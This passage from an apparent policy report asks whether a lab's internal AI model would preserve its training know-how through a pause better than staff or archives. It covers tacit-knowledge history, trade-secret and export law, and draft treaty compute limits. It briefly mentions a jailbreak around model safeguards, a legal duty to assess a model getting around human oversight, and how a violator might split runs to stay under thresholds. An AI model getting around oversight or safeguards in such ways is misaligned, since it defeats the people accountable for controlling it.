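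Engineers should grade each answer without knowing which copy produced it, and they should count the harm from bad advice as well as the number of correct diagnoses. A model whose answers name the right cause 60% of the time and otherwise express uncertainty may be more useful than one whose answers are right 70% of the time but otherwise confidently name a wrong cause, which the team then spends time investigating.

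Twenty failures would be too few to show whether training helped. Suppose the untrained copy solved 10 and the trained copy solved 14. Six were solved only by the trained copy, and two only by the untrained copy. If the copies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 29% of the time. With 100 failures and the same proportions, that chance would fall to about 0.2%. Few labs have had 100 serious failures of large runs, but they could include bugs from smaller experiments. OpenAI's two tests already contain about 60 problems, though the company could use only those that arose after the cutoff.

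Outsiders could attempt a small version with the logs from Marin or K2-Horizon. Because these logs are public on the web, general models may already have been trained on them, so the researchers would need a model whose training data ended before the failures occurred. They would also have only a handful of large failures to work with.

For a pause, the lab should report results for runs about the size of those in the records separately from results for much larger runs. A violator would probably be repeating runs of the recorded size, while a lab restarting lawfully would attempt the larger ones.

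## Internal models compared with departing employees and archives

Suppose someone claims that an internal model holds a lab's training know-how more completely than any departing employee or archive. If that were true, whoever had the weights after a five-year pause would be better placed than someone who had hired the lab's best engineer or kept all its files. The claim rests on five premises:

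1. The lab's staff recorded the important know-how.
2. The lab trained the model on those records.
3. The weights retained the know-how.
4. Someone who needs it can draw it out.
5. It is still correct when they use it.

A lesson drops out if any of these fails for it. Suppose each premise holds for 80% of the lessons that have got that far. The share that reaches the person who needs it is then

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

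The 80% figure is invented, and real losses would be uneven. A routine lesson, such as the standard settings for a new run, will probably get through every stage. A lesson that one engineer learned from a single incident may never enter the records, and if it does, it is less likely to stay in the weights and appear in an answer.

### The case for and against each premise

Engineers do nearly all their work on computers, so a frontier lab probably records more of its own practice than any factory did. Marin's issue threads even include failed fixes. But people write down what they have noticed and think a colleague will need. An experienced engineer who decides at a glance that an odd chart is harmless usually doesn't record that decision, and engineers settle many other matters by talking.

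Google has trained on a trillion tokens of its own records, so a company can do this at a very large scale, but no lab is known to have included its training post-mortems. The log of a training run isn't complete until the run ends, so no model has been trained on the full record of how it was built. The lab has to train again to include that record, and a pause that began soon after its best run might forbid this. The model would then lack the lessons of the most advanced run, which a violator of the pause would probably want most.

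A large model's weights have enough capacity to store every post-mortem a lab is likely to have, but the model can easily fail to retain a fact that appears only once in its training data.

Know-how seems easiest to retrieve from a model. A user can describe a failing run in ordinary words, without knowing which team once had the same problem or what that team called it. After a pause, however, the user may be a newcomer who doesn't know that badly shuffled data can disturb the loss. Such a user won't ask about shuffling and can't easily tell a fluent wrong answer from a right one. Giving the model the run's logs helps, since it can then identify shuffling as a possible cause without being asked about it. Even so, the best score OpenAI published on its hardest past problems was below 10%.

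The mathematics of optimizers won't change in five years, but advice tied to particular chips or run sizes can become obsolete. Stale advice is harder to spot in a model than in an archive, where each message has a date and an author and a reader can see later corrections. Training mixes the advice and the correction together, so the model may well repeat bad advice that staff gave for three years if they gave the correction for only three months.

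### Twenty-five thousand years of reading

A model's clearest advantage over a person is the amount of text it can train on. In a study of their own company's workforce, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate reading times by assuming 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token. At that speed, someone who did nothing but read for a working year of 2,000 hours would get through

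$$\frac{250 \times 60 \times 2{,}000}{0.75} = 40 \text{ million tokens}$$

Five years of this covers 200 million tokens, or 0.02% of a trillion-token collection like Google's. Reading the whole collection would take 25,000 years.

The comparison overstates the model's advantage, because most of a large company's trillion tokens would not help anyone train a frontier system. The 100,000 post-mortems in the earlier estimate of a model's capacity come to 200 million tokens, exactly what one person could read in five years, and an engineer would pick out the few thousand relevant to the job. A thousand engineers who never read the same page could also cover 20% of the collection in five years. Real colleagues read many of the same pages, but they know whom to ask about what they haven't read.

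A pause breaks up that network, and a model's breadth could then be very useful. The model might connect a memory fault that one team logged in 2024 with a loss spike that puzzled another team in 2026, after everyone on both teams has left.

A model trained on all of a lab's records can still lack know-how that staff never wrote down. If staff recorded 60% of what they knew, a model that had perfectly absorbed every document would hold that 60% plus whatever it could infer. An engineer who worked on the training run knows a small part of the recorded 60% and some of the unrecorded 40%. Adding more records of the same kinds broadens the model's knowledge but may add very little of what is missing.

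### Can a model hold more than its archive?

A model trained on an archive can't contain more recorded fact than the archive does. This seems to me the most serious objection to the claim, and it can be stated exactly.

 Write *K* for the lab's know-how, *R* for its records and *W* for the weights, and let *I* measure, in bits, how much one of these reveals about another. Leaving aside what the model learned from public text, everything in the weights that is particular to the lab came through the records, so

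$$I(K;W) \le I(K;R)$$

Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Training can lose information about the lab but can't create any.

An archive can hold information that is hard to use. For example, the rule that a steady test loss points to the data may exist in the archive only as a pattern across 50 incident reports, and a model may already have learned that pattern. Any advantage the model has over its archive must therefore come from synthesizing the information and making it easier to access.

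A general model that can search the full archive also offers both. Fifty incident reports of 2,000 tokens each come to 100,000 tokens, which a current model can take in at once. To find patterns across all 100,000 post-mortems, a lab could run a general model over them in 2,000 batches of 50 and have it write up its findings with references to the originals. An engineer could then check each conclusion against the incidents behind it, which nobody can do with a conclusion that exists only in the weights.

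The invented 80% figures give a rough estimate of how well search has to work. Someone using the archive doesn't need a model to have been trained on the lesson or to have retained it. They need staff to have recorded the lesson (80%), the search to find it, and the lesson to still be correct (80%). The archive matches the model's 33% if the search finds about 51% of the recorded lessons, and beats it if the search finds more. Nvidia's trained model did stay ahead of an untrained one when both had retrieval, but those were 2023 models. The case for the internal model as the more complete store is weak while the archive survives.

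If the archive is gone, the internal model is the fullest remaining store, even if it is patchy. Many companies delete staff chats on a schedule, so a model trained in 2026 might in 2031 still retain something from a conversation that is no longer in the archive.

But losing the archive also removes the means of checking the model. If the model recommends holding the learning rate down for 300 steps, nobody can look up whether the number was 300 or 500, or whether any engineer ever used such a setting. The only way left to check is to run training tests. A pause would restrict those tests for a lawful lab, and a violator would have to use computing time on them.

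An archive and a model differ less in size than one might expect. At about four bytes a token, a trillion tokens of text takes up roughly 4 terabytes, around five times the size of the largest K2-Horizon model. The 200 million tokens of post-mortems would take up less than a gigabyte, so a thief who knew what to look for could carry them on a phone. The archive's main protection against copying is that it is usually spread across many systems with separate permissions, whereas a model's weights are a single set of files.

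| | Departing employee | Archive | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breadth** | A tiny fraction of the records, plus firsthand experience | Everything that staff recorded and kept | Potentially all the records, unevenly retained |
| **Exactness** | Good for things used often, otherwise rough | Exact | Good for repeated text, unreliable for text that appeared once |
| **Unrecorded judgment** | Often strong in the person's own area | None | Only what it can infer from recorded choices |
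| **Failed attempts** | Those the person saw or heard about | Those that somebody logged | Patterns across many, with few reliable details of any one |
| **Ease of search** | Easy, while the person is available and willing | Depends on the search tool and on knowing the right terms | Easy to question, but a newcomer may not know what to ask |
| **Errors** | Forgetting and misremembering | Old mistakes, with dates and authors | Old mistakes without dates, and invented details |
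| **Aging** | Skill fades without practice, though the person can learn | Fixed, and useful only while the hardware and methods are similar | The same, unless someone trains it further |
| **Copying** | Impossible, though the person can teach others | Easy once someone has access to every system | Easy for anyone with access to the weights |

### The laser that nobody could build from papers

The employee's advantage in unrecorded judgment has some historical support. Around 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, and British laboratories set out to copy it. The sociologist Harry Collins followed their attempts in *The TEA Set* (1974). None of the laboratories he studied built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had built one, and advice from an intermediary who had only read or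 heard about the laser wasn't enough. Collins later explained that the length of certain electrical leads was one important detail. Some builders had kept the leads short without realizing that the length mattered, so they could not have mentioned this in a paper.

An internal model is rather like the intermediary, since it has a lot of secondhand information but has never run a cluster. But the British teams were working from articles and conversations, without the Canadians' daily logs, purchase orders and photographs, any of which might have shown how long the leads were. Collins's study is strong evidence against relying on publications, but much weaker evidence against relying on a full archive.

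Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because governments kept very full records. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi argue that if the world stopped building these weapons, it could lose the practical skills needed to make them. Those skills are largely tacit. Physics Today quotes Mackenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge, the opposite of tacit knowledge, as information that people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy. Much of a weapon designer's skill lay in judging how far to trust a computer simulation of an untested device.

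Early atomic bomb projects give some support to the idea that documents alone are not enough to pass on know-how. The Manhattan Project took just under three years. The Soviet Union took four, even though it had detailed plans from spies, and Britain took more than five, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. If documents were enough, the later projects should have been faster.

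But they needed more than knowledge. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, and institutions able to run a large construction project. A country that spends years producing plutonium may be slow for reasons that have little to do with skill. Similarly, a violator of an AI pause may have the know-how but be slowed by a shortage of chips.

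An American experiment in the 1960s came closer to separating knowledge from materials. According to Nautilus, the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a credible bomb from unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper, but the laboratory did not ask them to build the bomb, which would have required the practical skills that Mackenzie and Spinardi describe. Documents and general ability were evidently enough for the design, and a capable general model with public research papers might give as much help to someone planning a training run.

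### Fogbank

When the United States decided in 2000 to resume making Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76 warhead, it had lost the experienced staff, much of the documentation and the working environment needed to make it. Godsberg writes in *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* that the original plant had closed at least partly because the material is extremely hazardous. Fox News quotes a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, which found that the responsible agency had "kept few records of the process" in the 1980s. Almost all the staff with expertise had since retired or left.

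In March 2007 engineers had a tentative process, but the material had problems in final tests. That September the agency made Fogbank a major priority, and that effort failed too. Finding a process that worked took another year and $69 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. The first refurbished warhead reached the Navy seven months later.

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, traced the trouble to an impurity that was present in the original ingredients but removed by modern purification. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s did not know that the material depended on it, so the agency could have kept every worker and every written instruction and still have made bad Fogbank. This is the same kind of gap as the laser builders' leads, and an internal model trained on the agency's documents would have had it too. Its best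 chance would have been to notice the impurity in old chemical measurements, if anyone had taken them and they were in the training data.

Some observers dispute that the episode shows a loss of expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the watchdog's report shows terrible management but doesn't show that technical expertise was lacking. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concludes that the agency simply had to give the work some emphasis. These readings are compatible with a loss of knowledge, since better managers would have discovered it sooner. They suggest that a determined organization can recover what it has lost, given enough resources. However, the Fogbank engineers could run one experiment after another, which a lab could not do with frontier training runs during a pause.

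The weapons laboratories now try to keep their know-how in more than one place. A magazine from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes both a research center that preserves records and new ways of teaching weapons work. Some advocates of disarmament want such know-how to fade. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse. For anyone who hoped that an AI pause would become permanent in this way, a surviving internal model would be a drawback, because it could slow the loss of tacit knowledge about training AI.

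### What one engineer can take

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and nearly all of them went to OpenAI. xAI sued one engineer, Xuechen Li, in August and sued OpenAI in September.

Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) describes what departing xAI staff allegedly took. Li allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. Another employee allegedly copied files to a personal device, including a recording of a meeting in which Musk discussed the company's plans. Two kept work chats on their own devices. One tried and failed to open an internal xAI document about data center optimization after starting at OpenAI. xAI did not claim that two others had taken anything.

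Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI encouraged the thefts or used what the employees took. The final dismissal came in June. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin thought it would be "futile" to continue. The case against OpenAI ended without a trial of what the employees took, so the items listed above remain allegations.

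Even so, it shows that an employee and an archive aren't always separate. An engineer with the whole code base in a cloud account has the exact text and can also explain it. The failed attempt to open the data center document, if it happened as alleged, suggests that even someone who had worked at xAI couldn't recall its contents. The two who allegedly took nothing still left with whatever they had learned at xAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin regarded questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring.

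An older case suggests how quickly former employees can make progress with a copied code base. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* recounts how the self-driving company WeRide accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware of copying source code for a new rival, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities. WeRide's expert said it was impossible to develop them independently in that time, and the court found this persuasive enough for a preliminary order. However, the expert was working for one side, and the case doesn't show how much AllRide could have achieved with only the people or only the code.

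An internal model lacks a departing engineer's firsthand experience, but it was trained on every team's work. It also stays available to the lab, while former engineers may take other jobs or refuse to help. After five years in a different field, an engineer will have forgotten a good deal. The most useful arrangement for a restart would probably be a few former staff with the archive and a model to search it, since the staff would know which of the model's suggestions to distrust.

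### Do records grow more complete when agents do the work?

All of this could change as AI agents take over the work, because an agent leaves a written record of nearly everything it does. If an agent tries three settings and abandons them, the log normally contains every command and error message, while an engineer who does the same may leave no record.

In figures published by Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, agents directed by Anthropic employees were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organization. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) adds that the six-to-one figure excludes agents that run entirely on their own.

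Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites the study's estimate that a person would need 424 hours to read one week of agent output in engineering and research. A week has 168 hours. At the study's reading speed, that output is about 8.5 million tokens per person per week. About 2,400 such people would generate a trillion tokens in a 50-week year, as much as Google's entire training collection. Engineers can no longer read even their own agents' logs, so such a store is useful only with a model that searches the logs or has trained on them.

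The work in those logs appears competent. The Korean summary describes a comparison between agent-written and human-written code that the same person had committed in the same month and directory. Both were equally likely to need deletion or reversal later. Staff are also writing down more of their methods. "Meta-work", which includes writing instructions for Claude, monitoring agents and documenting ways of working, rose from 10% to 22% of a sample of chats. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in a form that AI can harvest.

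It is less clear that the logs capture judgment. About 80% of the time in interactive sessions is spent waiting for a person. That person may then write only one line telling the agent to take the second option, so the log contains the choice without the reason. The important discussion may have happened elsewhere. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Hochstein relays the researchers' explanation that engineers now do more strategic work, which takes more conversation. Unless someone transcribes those meetings, the company could be recording far more of its routine work but a smaller share of its judgment.

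People may also become a poorer store of know-how. Junior staff have traditionally picked up tacit knowledge by working beside senior staff, and the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) includes an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. According to notes on the study, staff now take routine questions to Claude first, and mentoring has declined. Each question put to Claude leaves a written answer that a model could train on, but fewer colleagues learn from the exchange.

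Nobody has published evidence that a company can turn agent logs into a good internal model. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* analyzes only records of human work, not agent-generated data. A model trained on agents' logs might learn from their failed attempts, or it might pick up their habits, including the bad ones. It would also need a way to distinguish the few decisions that mattered from millions of tokens of routine output, and the people who could identify those decisions are the ones who would leave during a pause.

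## Who owns, holds and can use internal models today

A lab can own a model and still be forbidden to let some of its engineers use it. Anthropic was in that position for two weeks in June 2026, after the US government restricted its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The episode involved four kinds of control, held by different parties.

Legal ownership is the right to treat the weights as property, including selling or licensing them. Custody is physical or technical possession of a copy. Permission to use a model can be as narrow as one engineer's login. Courts and governments can have the power to order a shutdown or deletion without owning or holding the weights.

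| Kind of control | Who had it over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Anthropic |
| Custody | Anthropic, and any cloud company whose machines held a copy |
| Permission to use | No ordinary customers. The order still allowed use by staff who were US citizens or permanent residents |
| Power to order a shutdown | The US Commerce Department |

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. When a lab's model runs in a cloud company's data center, the weights are on that company's machines. Encryption and access rules may keep the cloud company's staff from copying the weights, but the company can still turn the machines off.

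Outside customers used both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so neither is an internal model as this report defines the term. But a similar order could cover a model that a lab reserved for its own staff.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after the models' launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

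The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the warning to a researcher at Amazon. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

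Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the legal basis for Commerce's license requirement. Commerce imposed it through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. But the requirement applied to foreign nationals of every country, and the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

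Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. This happens only if the technology is "released" to the person. Letting an employee work directly with the weights probably counts as a release. A customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights, the design or the source code, so calling that a release is hard to justify, according to the essay.

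Customers can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Commerce could cite this as a reason to treat a chat as a release, but it would be a weak one, because the same regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. For an internal model, the government's case would be stronger against staff who handle the weights than against those who only ask the model questions.

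The order didn't cover employees who were US citizens or permanent residents, so some internal use was lawful throughout, but Anthropic didn't say in its statement whether those employees kept using the models. Rozenshtein warned that excluding foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to about 200 outside organizations, and that some of them still had access to it during the shutdown.

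Commerce eased the order on June 26 with a second letter, which allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 and, Reddie reports, Anthropic's own foreign employees to use it too. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce removed the license requirement for both models in a third letter on June 30, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release.

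Commerce restricted who could receive or use the models but let every copy stay where it was. It never took possession of the weights or ordered Anthropic to delete them. The restrictions ended a week after a legal technology company sued to challenge them, so the episode is weak evidence of what a court would let the government do.

### Trade secrets in weights and in people's heads

US law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because rivals don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An internal model's weights should easily qualify if the lab restricts who can copy them. Labs depend heavily on this protection because copyright covers what people create, and no person wrote the numbers in a model. If the weights became public, the lab might have little legal protection left.

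A lesson stored in a model's weights, such as the engineer's 300-step remedy for the diverging run, can itself be a trade secret. Someone could steal the remedy along with the weights, or take it alone by tricking the model into revealing it. A rival may lawfully work out the same remedy from public research, because the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act permits independent derivation. Two companies' models could therefore give the same advice even though only one company obtained it lawfully. To determine which one did, a court might need to compare each model with a similar one that was not trained on the records.

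Systematic questioning can be unlawful even if each answer is freely available. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a rival had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court held that taking so many automatically might still be an improper way to get a trade secret. A lab could make a similar argument against someone who distilled its model, though the argument would be weaker if the lab had put the secret into a public model and done little to stop the model from revealing it.

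Engineers who leave a lab may use their general skill anywhere. For example, an engineer who has learned that an unstable restart often calls for a lower learning rate can apply that at the next job. A lab can more easily claim the exact setting for its own system as a trade secret, and in some jurisdictions an engineer who takes it has no defense in having only memorized it. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that a memorized customer list has the same protection as a written one.

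Much of a lab's tacit knowledge is hard to claim as a trade secret. A company that sues has to identify its secret with reasonable precision, which is hard when the secret is an engineer's sense of which loss spikes are harmless. If the company trains a model that reproduces this judgment, it can point to the weights in court, even if nobody can explain what the model learned.

Courts can also do more about a copied model than about a departing engineer. Under the federal act, a judge can't bar someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows. The act has no such limit for a model's weights, so a judge could order a company to destroy a stolen copy. Files about a lab's working environment can be trade secrets too. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that coordinates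 them.

### Claims over other people's records

Employees usually have no ownership claim on a model that learned from their work. US copyright law treats the employer as the author of what staff write as part of their jobs, which generally includes code, design documents and bug reports. Privacy law gives employees narrower rights. California's privacy act has covered employees' personal information since 2023. European data-protection law requires a legal basis for using such information, and employers can seldom rely on consent, because staff may not feel free to refuse. A chat message that mentions the 300-step setting may well be personal information, even though the setting itself isn't.

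Customers and partners often have stronger claims, because a contract limits what the lab may do with their material. An incident log may contain code that a customer supplied to reproduce a bug. A lab's repository may also hold a chip supplier's confidential manuals, which would be very useful to a model that helps with training runs. The lab may be entitled to hold those files for one purpose but not to train on them.

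In October 2026 that problem surfaced at Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX had recently bought. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* traces it to the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, SpaceX's personal AI agent. Cursor's engineers discovered a potential problem while the company was developing Grok Bot and SpaceX was still acquiring it. An investigation doesn't establish that confidential data reached SpaceX or that any model trained on it.

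The companies announced a partnership in April to speed up model training, but they remained separate until the acquisition closed on August 14, according to Cursor (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Warns Staffers to Limit Contact With Cursor Employees* (2026) reports that in May the top lawyer at xAI, now SpaceX's AI unit, told staff to limit contact with Cursor's employees to what the partnership required. If confidential files were shared before August 14, one company disclosed them to another. After that date both had the same owner, but the purchase alone wouldn't have canceled Cursor's existing promises to its customers.

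Because of the same purchase, OpenAI announced on August 28 that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor, with a proposed cutoff of November 12. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the company said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms. Cursor used the models without owning them, so OpenAI could withdraw them after the contract's notice period.

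Buying a company's records doesn't always give the buyer the right to train on them. SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train its Grok models. Constantin (2026) points out in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that in Europe, a defunct company can't sell what it never had a right to.

### Do the weights contain copies?

Two European courts ruled within a week of each other in November 2025 on whether a model contains the works it was trained on. The High Court in London ruled first, on a claim by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, which took place outside Britain, and argued instead that importing the finished model amounted to importing an infringing copy.

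The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion wasn't one, because its weights did not store Getty's photographs. Getty hadn't claimed that they did, and argued instead that the copying involved in making the model was enough. The court later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case about nine well-known German songs. OpenAI's models had reproduced the lyrics almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics, because the match was too close to be a coincidence. It held that lyrics people can get back out of the weights are copies under German law, even if they exist there only as numbers spread across the model.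 It also held that the legal exception for analyzing text and data didn't cover this kind of storage.

The London and Munich rulings conflict less than they first appear to, because the courts had different evidence. The evidence in London was that the model didn't store the works at issue, while the Munich court had evidence that OpenAI's models did store the works in that case. Together, the rulings suggest asking whether a particular model stores particular works, which is also how researchers measure memorization.

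Copyright is the lesser problem for most internal records, because the lab owns the copyright in what its staff wrote. It matters for material that belongs to others, such as a supplier's manual or a partner's code. But copyright protects wording, not facts, so a model that recommends a setting from the manual in different words may reveal a trade secret without copying anything that copyright protects.

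### Orders to delete a model

US regulators have ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which had used some customers' photos to develop face-recognition technology. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photos after people deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed even partly with users' photos.

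The commission used the same remedy in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. In 2023 it required Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, to delete algorithms derived from videos that staff had improperly viewed. None of the three orders concerned a frontier model, and all came from settlements, so no judge had to decide whether deletion was proportionate.

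An order with Everalbum's "in whole or in part" wording would cover an entire internal model even if only 0.1% of its training data were a customer's confidential code. It would also cover any later model the lab had made by training that one further. It is less clear whether the order would cover a model trained only on text the first one wrote. The lab could offer to retrain without the disputed files, but this would be very expensive and, during a pause, perhaps illegal.

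Verifying deletion is hard even for ordinary files. In one test, SpaceX's coding tool Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times less. The company wiped the customer data, but Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that it remained unclear how customers could confirm this. Model weights are easier to find than scattered uploads because they are large and a lab normally tracks where it runs them. But a deletion order binds the company it names and would not remove a copy that a thief has already taken.

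### Current rules on models used only inside a lab

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires for internal use | Must a lab disclose training on internal records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | A published framework covering the risks of internal use and the security of unreleased weights, and regular risk summaries for the state | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | A published framework on similar lines | No |
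| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No such duty known |
| EU AI Act | In force | Depends on whether a staff-only model counts as being on the market | Not for a purely internal model |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Risk management and security throughout a model's life | No |

SB 53 has the most explicit rules. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That total includes both the original training and any later training, so a staff-only version of a frontier model that is further trained on company records is also covered. By a common estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, training a one-trillion-parameter model on one trillion tokens of those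 records would on its own take 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, only 6% of the threshold.

These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. That summary doesn't have to be public. The law requires a public report on a new model only when the developer makes the model available to others, so a model used only by staff doesn't need one.

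SB 53 requires labs to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a rival stole a lab's best internal model, the lab might therefore have nothing to report under that provision, even though the rival would now have much of the lab's recorded know-how.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of California's 15 days. Illinois mainly adds an audit. If the auditors examine how a lab protects its internal models, they may learn of models unknown to outsiders, though not necessarily what data they were trained on.

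The training summaries that the EU AI Act requires cover only models on the European market. The act's preamble indicates that a company's own model isn't on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes, those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights aren't affected. A model that writes much of the code in a lab's products might fail the second condition. The preamble also says that the most capable models, which the act calls models with systemic risk, should always be subject to the relevant duties. It is uncertain how that applies to a model that never leaves the company.

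Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice accept more specific duties. They agree to protect weights throughout a model's life and to keep a secure internal register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights. They must also tell the EU's AI Office about a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, within five days. This reporting duty applies even if no one is hurt, unlike California's rule on stolen weights. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed the code, xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has refused to sign.

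Even a complete register would show where a model's weights are, but not what the model was trained on. California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, applies only to AI that developers make for the public. A lab can therefore train an internal model on all its design documents and incident logs without telling the public, and a regulator would have to ask to find out.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines may provide one way to require disclosure. Under them, a model remains the same model when its developer trains it further, so Gemini for Google could count as a later stage of Gemini, which is on the European market. It is unclear from the guidelines whether Gemini's public training summary would then have to cover the trillion tokens of records that Google used only for its staff version.

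## Who could hold internal models during a pause

Most proposals to pause or slow AI limit new training. A lab's internal model would already exist when a pause began, so what the lab could do with it would depend on rules written mainly for other purposes.

### What five proposals allow

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work toward superintelligence until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Further training of any model that existed before the treaty would count as post-training, which would be capped at 10²³. Labs would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10²², but could do smaller runs without telling anyone.

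If training takes six calculations per parameter per token, these limits would affect a lab that wanted to update a one-trillion-parameter internal model as follows.

| New records | Calculations needed | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 post-mortems (200 million tokens) | 1.2 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| Ten million tokens of chosen post-mortems, expanded into 4.6 billion synthetic tokens | 2.8 × 10²² | Approval needed |
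| One trillion tokens, as at Google | 6 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

The lab could train on every post-mortem eight times without asking for approval. Because the limits apply to each run, it might also try to split a larger update into several small ones. If it wanted approval for the synthetic version, which would probably teach the model more, it would have to report all the training data and code. Inspectors from a rival country could then read its incident logs, but only under supervision and without taking copies.

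MIRI's drafters chose the post-training limit with public models in mind. Anyone can already download the weights of many large models, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it can stop people from modifying them heavily. The draft treats a lab's private models the same way, so the lab could keep running them.

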